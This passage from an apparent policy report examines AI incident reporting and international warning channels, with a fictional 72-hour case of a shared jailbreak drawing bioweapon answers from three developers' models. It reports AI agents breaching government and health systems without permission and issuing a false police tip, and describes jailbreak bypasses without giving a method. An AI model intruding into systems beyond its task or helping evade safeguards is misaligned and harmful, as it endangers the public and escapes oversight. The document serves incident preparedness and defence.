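Press accounts differ on whether Australia will require developers to report incidents. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says Australia "will make it mandatory" for companies to report immediately when their models go rogue. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, also describes reporting as mandatory, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall* describes six binding obligations. But UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing the Guardian, says the government will only consider the six obligations, including prompt notice of incidents.

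Recommendation 3 asks the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Albanese left out the word "consider" when he told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting". He has made a political promise, but by accepting the recommendation his government formally committed only to considering a reporting duty. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) also notes that the review creates no reporting rule and sets no start date.

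| Status in late November 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| In force | No new duty, so developers still decide whether to report |
| Promised | A safety regulator that can test models and impose large penalties; national standards by the end of 2026; an AI bill, expected in parliament in early 2027 |
| To be considered | Mandatory reporting within a set time; criminal penalties for gross breaches of the rules; a separate offence of failing to prevent harm |

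The proposed offence could apply to a company whose model did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Ten days after the announcement, the regulator was still planned and the reporting duties still proposed, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026).

HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregated news report, reports that the national standards are meant to set out how companies should notify the government, and that companies reporting on time can expect some protection from penalties. The length of the reporting period is unclear. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that the time between detection of a software vulnerability and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If he is right,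 even a 24-hour deadline would often be too late to warn other countries with the same vulnerability.

A firm duty would also only guarantee that the Australian government heard about an incident. If the same agent had entered a system in New Zealand, the government there would need its own reporting duty, a voluntary notice from the developer, or a call from Australia to find out.

### China's four phases

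China already has an emergency system that covers AI. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases, and in September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply them to generative AI. Zhang and colleagues describe the phases and suggest measures for each, including these:

1. **Prevention and preparedness:** Developers and authorities set up dedicated channels for disclosing incidents.
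2. **Monitoring and early warning:** Developers test models for dangerous abilities and watch for suspicious requests.
3. **Response and rescue:** Developers fix or restrict the model and report to regulators, the public or both.
4. **Recovery and reconstruction:** Developers investigate without assigning blame, and everyone rehearses for the next incident.

The TC260 guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The categories cover incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks, planted backdoors and tampering with models. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 also lists AI security, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area for monitoring and prevention.

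The four phases don't amount to a detailed duty to report. The guidelines are advisory, and Zhang and colleagues present the dedicated channels as something China could build. They write that current regulations require incident reporting, but that preparation for catastrophic risks remains underdeveloped. The clearest binding duty is in Article 14 of the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, which requires providers to act and report to the authorities when they discover illegal content or a user employing their service for illegal activity. That would cover a user planning an attack, but it applies much less clearly to an agent that breaks into a server on its own.

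The reporting they discuss goes to domestic authorities or the public. A foreign government would depend on Beijing to pass on a report, which is one reason a working US–China channel would be valuable.

### Plans and exercises in 24 countries

Few governments seem to have practised any of this together. A November 2026 study, World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), compares 24 countries, including Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each topic it assigns a country to one of five tiers and treats the top two as "relatively stable arrangements". Three of its topics bear on emergencies:

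| Topic | What a country needs for the top two tiers | Countries that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency response | A plan that covers AI, a record of an exercise or a real response, and arrangements for coordination, review or recovery | About 40% |
| Incident reporting | An official channel, a legal duty to report and a published record of handling an incident | 6 |
| Cross-border notice and exercises | A multinational exercise with an AI scenario, plus a sharing agreement that covers AI or a joint warning | 7 |

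The 40% works out to ten countries, based on the study's totals. A country that has handled a real incident can qualify on emergency response without holding an exercise, so fewer than ten may have rehearsed their plans. High-income countries did better overall.

The researchers used only public evidence and recorded a country as lacking an arrangement when they found none. Governments often keep emergency plans secret, so the true numbers could be higher. The writing group works at Chinese institutions, although one of the project's two leaders is at the University of Cambridge. Neither point accounts for the gap between taking part in international bodies, where 14 of the 24 qualified, and cross-border notice and exercises, where only seven did.

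The World Internet Conference study recommends specialist contacts in each country, agreed criteria for escalation, response deadlines and joint exercises. It cites a World Health Organization exercise in April 2026 that tested how information and staff would move between countries during a disease outbreak. An AI exercise could be much smaller. Two agencies could send each other a fake warning at 3 am on a Sunday and measure how long it takes to reach someone who can act on it.

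### When to alert other countries

The countries also need to agree on what justifies an alert. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* proposes eight criteria for officials to check in order. The first two are whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident falls outside the scheme, as military uses do. The third is a short list of events that trigger an alert at once, before anyone has confirmed harm: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control.

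For other incidents, officials would ask whether the incident is part of a pattern, how severe the harm is on a five-level scale, whether containing it requires several countries, and whether irreversible harm will spread beyond one country. The final criterion covers near misses that reveal a poorly controlled risk at other developers or in other countries.

People can't apply a trigger without the data it depends on, so the table below extends the proposal with suggestions for who would hold that data.

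| Trigger | Data needed | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a weapon of mass destruction | The conversation, and an expert view on whether the answer would work | The developer and a government laboratory |
| Stolen weights | Logs showing that a copy left | The developer or its cloud provider |
| Loss of control | The agent's actions and the limits on its task | The developer |
| A pattern of related incidents | Reports from several companies that define incidents in the same way | Nobody, unless companies and governments pool their reports |
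| Severe harm | Deaths, injuries, losses and disruption | Victims and local authorities |
| A near miss that others could repeat | How the safeguard failed, and who else relies on it | The developer and its rivals |

Gomez and Machado tested their criteria on real incidents and compared them with the EU and California rules. They found that rules requiring confirmed harm would apply too late to events such as the theft of model weights, because the developer sees the theft but not what the thief does next. Some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and journalists found them. Governments would therefore have to contribute data as well as receive it.

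They also warn that legal tests can be impractical under time pressure. An engineer can't decide overnight whether an agent has infringed fundamental rights under EU law. They suggest choosing measurable substitutes beforehand, which could be as simple as the number of people whose records the agent copied.

The loss-of-control trigger is too broad. Read literally, it would have triggered an international alert about the false murder tip in Philadelphia, which affected no other country. It would also have covered the Medicare breach, where an alert to Australia was warranted. The rule could separate the two cases by requiring that the agent either entered a system in another country without permission or is still running outside its developer's control.

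### The case against automatic sharing

Some governments might go further and agree to send one another every report that meets a trigger, with no official deciding case by case. This would prevent delay and favouritism, but it would have serious drawbacks.

One risk of warning other governments is that the report will leak, and this risk grows with the number of recipients. Suppose, for illustration, that each government has a 2% chance of leaking a given report, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among n governments is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10% for five governments and 38% for 24.

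Some recipients may be adversaries. An intelligence service that learns a jailbreak works on six companies' models could use it before the companies fix it. If China had belonged to an automatic warning scheme in September 2025, the scheme would have sent a report on that month's espionage campaign to the government that Anthropic suspected, possibly while the company was still banning accounts.

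Early reports can also be wrong about who is responsible. An agent's traffic usually comes from a commercial data centre, and in July 2026 Hugging Face at first could not tell whose agent had attacked it. A government might mistake a company's accident for espionage by the company's home state and retaliate. Conversely, a spy agency could pass off a deliberate intrusion as a runaway agent. A direct channel helps governments avoid mistaking an accident for espionage, since officials can quickly say which company the agent belongs to and that it has been stopped. To be believed, they would have to offer logs that the victim can compare with its own.

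The best reply to these objections is that governments can automatically share a few technical facts without saying who was responsible. Like an intelligence agency's tear-line summary, an alert could include the product at risk, the signs to look for, a harmless test and a fix, but leave out the suspect, the victims, the developer's name and the working attack. If the alert leaked, the attackers would learn that someone had noticed them, but they would gain no new means of attack. No one could retaliate against the suspect either, because the alert wouldn't name one. If the test would reveal the weakness to attackers, the sender could withhold it until the affected developers had deployed a fix.

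OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread quickly in China in early 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that China's computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important production data. A national vulnerability database also carried a warning that attackers might take it over. Any agency whose staff used OpenClaw, in any country, could have acted on this information without knowing of a specific attacker or victim.

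The country where the harm happened needs more than such an alert. Kenya's government would need to know which company's agent had entered the hospital so it could ask for the logs and hold the company responsible. That information should go to Kenya alone, from the developer or under a confidentiality arrangement. Australia would have gained little from a general warning that agents were getting into government statistics sites. It needed to know which site and when, and OpenAI had that information.

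## A worked example of the first 72 hours

Developers and governments can rehearse a warning to find out whether it would reach the right person. They have held several exercises on AI emergencies since 2024 but have published very little about how those exercises went.

### What exercises have shown

On 13 June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA brought more than 50 specialists to a Microsoft office in Virginia for a four-hour tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imagined emergency. According to CISA, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Scale AI took part, along with the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. They practised sharing information about a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) noted that CISA did not disclose the simulated incident. CISA has since posted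 scenarios online. Its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that a second exercise tested a draft of the agency's incident playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators.

The lessons officials stated publicly were modest. The first exercise helped CISA learn whom to contact at companies about AI incidents, according to Tech Newsday's *Big tech firms and US government join together*. A CISA official told CyberScoop that part of the work was agreeing on vocabulary with companies new to the field. OpenAI's email to a public inbox in Canberra two years later showed why both are useful. But CISA's accounts don't cover how long participants took to warn one another, what they held back or where the exchange broke down.

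The first exercise also covered only cybersecurity. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* quotes a definition of an incident that requires a threat to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. A chatbot that runs normally while it helps someone with a weapon would probably not have counted as an incident.

Later exercises with frontier developers reveal even less about notification. In April 2026, executives from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services joined a half-day exercise at the Pentagon. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, they had to find AI tools that could defend Army networks in an imagined Indo-Pacific crisis. The head of the Army's cyber command came away with 19 points for improvement, which the Army did not list. An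 OpenAI spokesperson confirmed in NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* that the company also runs its own preparedness exercises, but gave no results.

Organisers have published more about exercises for officials and outside experts. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating whether they faced one instead of responding. They also had to rely on whatever the developer chose to tell them. They found that giving specific, practical information to the most exposed organisations was more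 useful than broad warnings or silence.

The exercises on biological weapons began too late to test a developer's warning. They did not cover the weekend when a developer first notices a suspicious conversation and a phone call might still prevent the outbreak. In February 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Munich Security Conference ran an exercise in which extremists posed as a biotechnology startup and used AI design tools to engineer a virus. Nearly 55,000 people were already ill when the discussion opened. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 participants, including two from a company that makes synthetic DNA but none from a frontier developer. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, also built around a pandemic, whose 119 participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance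 and early warning systems.

The following case is fictional, as are its three American developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder and Birch belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), but Cedar, a younger company, does not. The case takes place on such a weekend in early December 2026, and all times are Pacific.

### Hour 0: Friday, 6 pm

A reviewer at Alder confirms that four accounts have used the same jailbreak to get answers about making a biological weapon. The accounts' similar wording suggests that one group runs all of them. Three accounts seem to be in the United States and one in New Zealand. Nobody at Alder knows whether the answers are correct or whether the group has a laboratory.

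The reviewer phones the duty lead, who brings in a lawyer and a biologist. Alder tells no outsiders yet. Only the biologist and one engineer may open the answers, which are dangerous if correct and may contain export-controlled data. Everyone else works from a description. Someone could easily undo this precaution by pasting an answer into the company's chat system.

The duty lead has to decide whether to ban the accounts. A ban would show the group that Alder has noticed it, and might drive it to another company's model. Leaving the accounts open could let the group get more answers. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) lists this choice between watching and stopping someone among nine topics an incident policy should settle. Alder's policy is to block the dangerous subject on the four accounts, show an ordinary error message, and ask the FBI before closing them.

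The policy also requires Alder to call the FBI if a user who seems to want a weapon receives a plausible answer about one. *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) argues for setting such clear triggers before a crisis. Without this trigger, Alder's staff might spend Friday evening debating whether the group is serious.

### Hour 2: Friday, 8 pm

Alder's engineers have tried the jailbreak on the public versions of other companies' models, using a harmless question that the safeguards would normally block. Birch's and Cedar's models both answer it. The biologist finds the group's answers plausible but can't confirm them.

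No law clearly requires Alder to tell anyone. Nobody has come to harm, so this is neither a critical safety incident in California nor a serious incident in the EU. The model did what its users asked, so this isn't a control incident under the federal guidance. The Super Intelligence Force's October demand for immediate reports doesn't clearly apply, since TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* describes the demand as covering agents that get out of control. Alder therefore has to rely on what the law permits it to share.

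The duty lead phones the FBI and, under the emergency exception, uploads the relevant conversations and the account records through a secure link. Alder does not send the rest of the users' histories.

Alder uses the FMF's channel to send Birch the method, the harmless test and a pattern to look for in its logs. Alder also gives Birch permission to pass the warning to the FBI, because the FMF's published list of permitted uses doesn't mention that. Alder leaves out the dangerous answers and withholds the users' names until the FBI has decided whether early bans would spoil its investigation.

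Alder has no secure channel to Cedar, so it emails and phones Cedar's security team with a case number and a request to call back. The message contains nothing about customers or release plans, which keeps the antitrust risk low. Nobody at Cedar answers, and Alder could now mistakenly record Cedar as warned.

### Hour 6: midnight

Birch has reproduced the problem and is testing a filter. Cedar still hasn't replied, so Alder calls CAISSI, the federal centre that tests advanced models. The duty officer there has a mobile number for one of Cedar's founders. Cedar's engineers check Alder's number on Alder's website, call back and collect the method through an encrypted link.

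This part of the example is optimistic, because it is 3 am in Washington and a small centre may have nobody on duty. In that case, Cedar might hear nothing until Monday.

On Saturday evening in New Zealand, Alder sends the police there the name and email address on the fourth account and tells them it suspects a link to the group. It can't safely send them the conversations, so the FBI agrees to pass those on. For a while, each police force has a different part of the file. The New Zealand officers might visit the user before the FBI is ready, or decide that a name and a vague warning don't justify a visit. Alder therefore gives each force the other's case number and a direct contact.

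### Hour 24: Saturday, 6 pm

Login records now show that someone used the New Zealand account from the same American address as the other three. Its owner may be a stranger whose password the group stole. Alder phones both police forces immediately, then sends the correction in writing to everyone who received the original claim. If the New Zealand police had already passed the name to another agency, the correction might never reach that agency.

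A government laboratory has examined the answers. Its assessment is classified, so Alder gets a one-sentence releasable summary with an instruction to keep treating the answers as dangerous, which is all Alder's engineers need to know.

Birch has deployed its filter and found a fifth account, which it reports directly to the FBI. Cedar rushed out a filter that blocks nearly every biology question, including those from hospital laboratories, and is now narrowing it. The FBI asks each company separately to close the accounts at 7 pm, so that the group can't move from one model to the next. Alder also sends the harmless test, without the full method, to developers whose models resisted the jailbreak, in case a variation works on them.

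### Hour 72: Monday, 6 pm

The FBI has identified two people and found no sign that they had laboratory equipment. The filters at all three companies block the jailbreak and every variation their engineers have tried.

Once the FBI has confirmed that publicity won't harm the investigation, Alder announces that it found and closed a way around its biological safeguards and warned other developers. It promises a fuller account within 30 days. It doesn't mention the method, the weapon, the suspects, Birch or Cedar.

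Alder's lawyer records why the company filed no report with California and what would change that.

The group may also have saved the answers it got, or tried a model that none of the three companies runs. The companies could easily stop looking once their own filters work, so Alder, Birch and Cedar each name someone to repeat the test every week.

### What each day of delay costs

Suppose the group, or others who learn the method, make n attempts a day on the rivals' models, and each attempt has a chance p of producing an answer that takes someone a real step closer to a weapon. If Alder warns the rivals after d days and they need one more day to fix their models, the expected number of such answers is s = n × p × (d + 1). If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one is about 1 − e⁻ˢ. That chance matters more here than the expected number, because a group may need only one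 such answer.

The table gives the expected number of successes, with the chance of at least one in brackets. All the inputs are invented.

| Attempts on the rivals' models | Warning after 6 hours | After 3 days | After 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a day, each with a 5% chance | 0.25 (22%) | 0.8 (55%) | 3.2 (96%) |
| 1 a week, each with a 1% chance | 0.002 (0.2%) | 0.006 (0.6%) | 0.02 (2%) |
| 40 a day, each with a 5% chance | 2.5 (92%) | 8 (over 99%) | 32 (over 99%) |

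With four attempts a day, waiting three days raises the chance of a success from about one in five to more than half. A developer that took the full 15 days California allows for reportable incidents would almost certainly be too late. If attempts are weak and come only once a week, three days make hardly any difference, and Alder could use them to check its facts. With 40 attempts a day, someone will probably succeed before even a fast warning takes effect. The warning is still worth sending, but the companies should put at least as much effort into finding the people who already have answers.

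A faster warning can also be less accurate. Suppose an early warning describes only one version of the jailbreak. The rivals install a filter and believe they are safe until they discover the mistake on day nine, which leaves their models exposed until day ten. If a six-hour warning has a 40% chance of being wrong in this way and a three-day warning has a 5% chance, the rivals' models stay exposed for an average of 4.75 days with the early warning and 4.3 days with the later one, so waiting is slightly better. The early warning is better only if its chance of being wrong is below about 35%.

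Alder can also combine the two options. If it sends the early warning, keeps checking and corrects any mistake on day three, the average exposure falls to 2.35 days. Alder has to describe in the early warning what it hasn't checked, so that the rivals keep looking for other versions in the meantime.

A false alarm also causes losses. Let q be the chance that the alarm is false, C the loss from a false alarm, a how many more successes a warning at six hours would prevent than one at three days, and L the average loss from each success. If three days of checking would expose a false alarm, Alder should warn early when (1 − q) × a × L > q × C.

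Assume that a false alarm costs Birch and Cedar a combined $4 million in staff time and refusals to legitimate biologists, and that one success in 1,000 leads to an attack costing $100 billion, so L is $100 million. With four attempts a day, a is 0.55, and Alder should warn early unless it is more than about 93% sure that the alarm is false. With one weak attempt a week, a is only about 0.004, and Alder should wait and check if the chance of a false alarm is above about 9%. Repeated false alarms would strengthen the case for checking first, because rivals would respond more slowly to the next alarm.

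These figures apply only to technical warnings. A false referral to the police could do far more harm to someone like the owner of the New Zealand account, so a developer needs stronger evidence to name a person than to warn its rivals.

### A checklist for before the emergency

Alder could have arranged everything it relied on that weekend in a few weeks, mostly with staff time.

| Prepare | What to arrange |
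|---|---|
| Contacts | Night-time numbers for the security lead at every frontier developer, including those outside the FMF, and for the FBI, CAISSI and a national agency in each large market. Call each one every quarter. |
| A way in | A monitored address and telephone number for warnings from others. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists inbound reporting channels and drills among the practices in the October federal guidance. |
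| Authentication | Encryption keys exchanged in advance, and a published number that recipients can call to check a message. |
| Templates | One-page messages for a rival, the police, a victim and a foreign agency, each with space for what the sender hasn't checked, and a separate form for corrections. |
| Authority to disclose | Written permission for the duty lead to send technical warnings and make emergency referrals without waiting for the chief executive, with a deputy and a lawyer on call. |
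| Dangerous material | One secure place to store it, and a list of who on each shift may open it. |
| Containment | A short-term plan for each system. Brennen recommends writing one before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. |
| Contracts | Terms that settle which vendor notifies whom. Participants in a NIST workshop wanted stronger terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. |
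| Practice | A two-hour drill with a stopwatch, including at least one rival outside the FMF. Publish how long each warning took to reach someone who could act. |

During an emergency, the duty lead should watch for these signs that an exchange is failing:

- An hour has passed and no person has acknowledged the warning.
- Two agencies each believe that the other is handling it.
- The same item has stayed "not yet checked" for a day, and nobody is checking it.
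- Managers are rewriting the technical facts to make them less embarrassing.
- A rival reports a fix but hasn't run the test.
- People who can't use the dangerous material are asking to see it.
- A correction has gone to fewer people than the original claim.
- A recipient learns something important from the news that the developer already knew.
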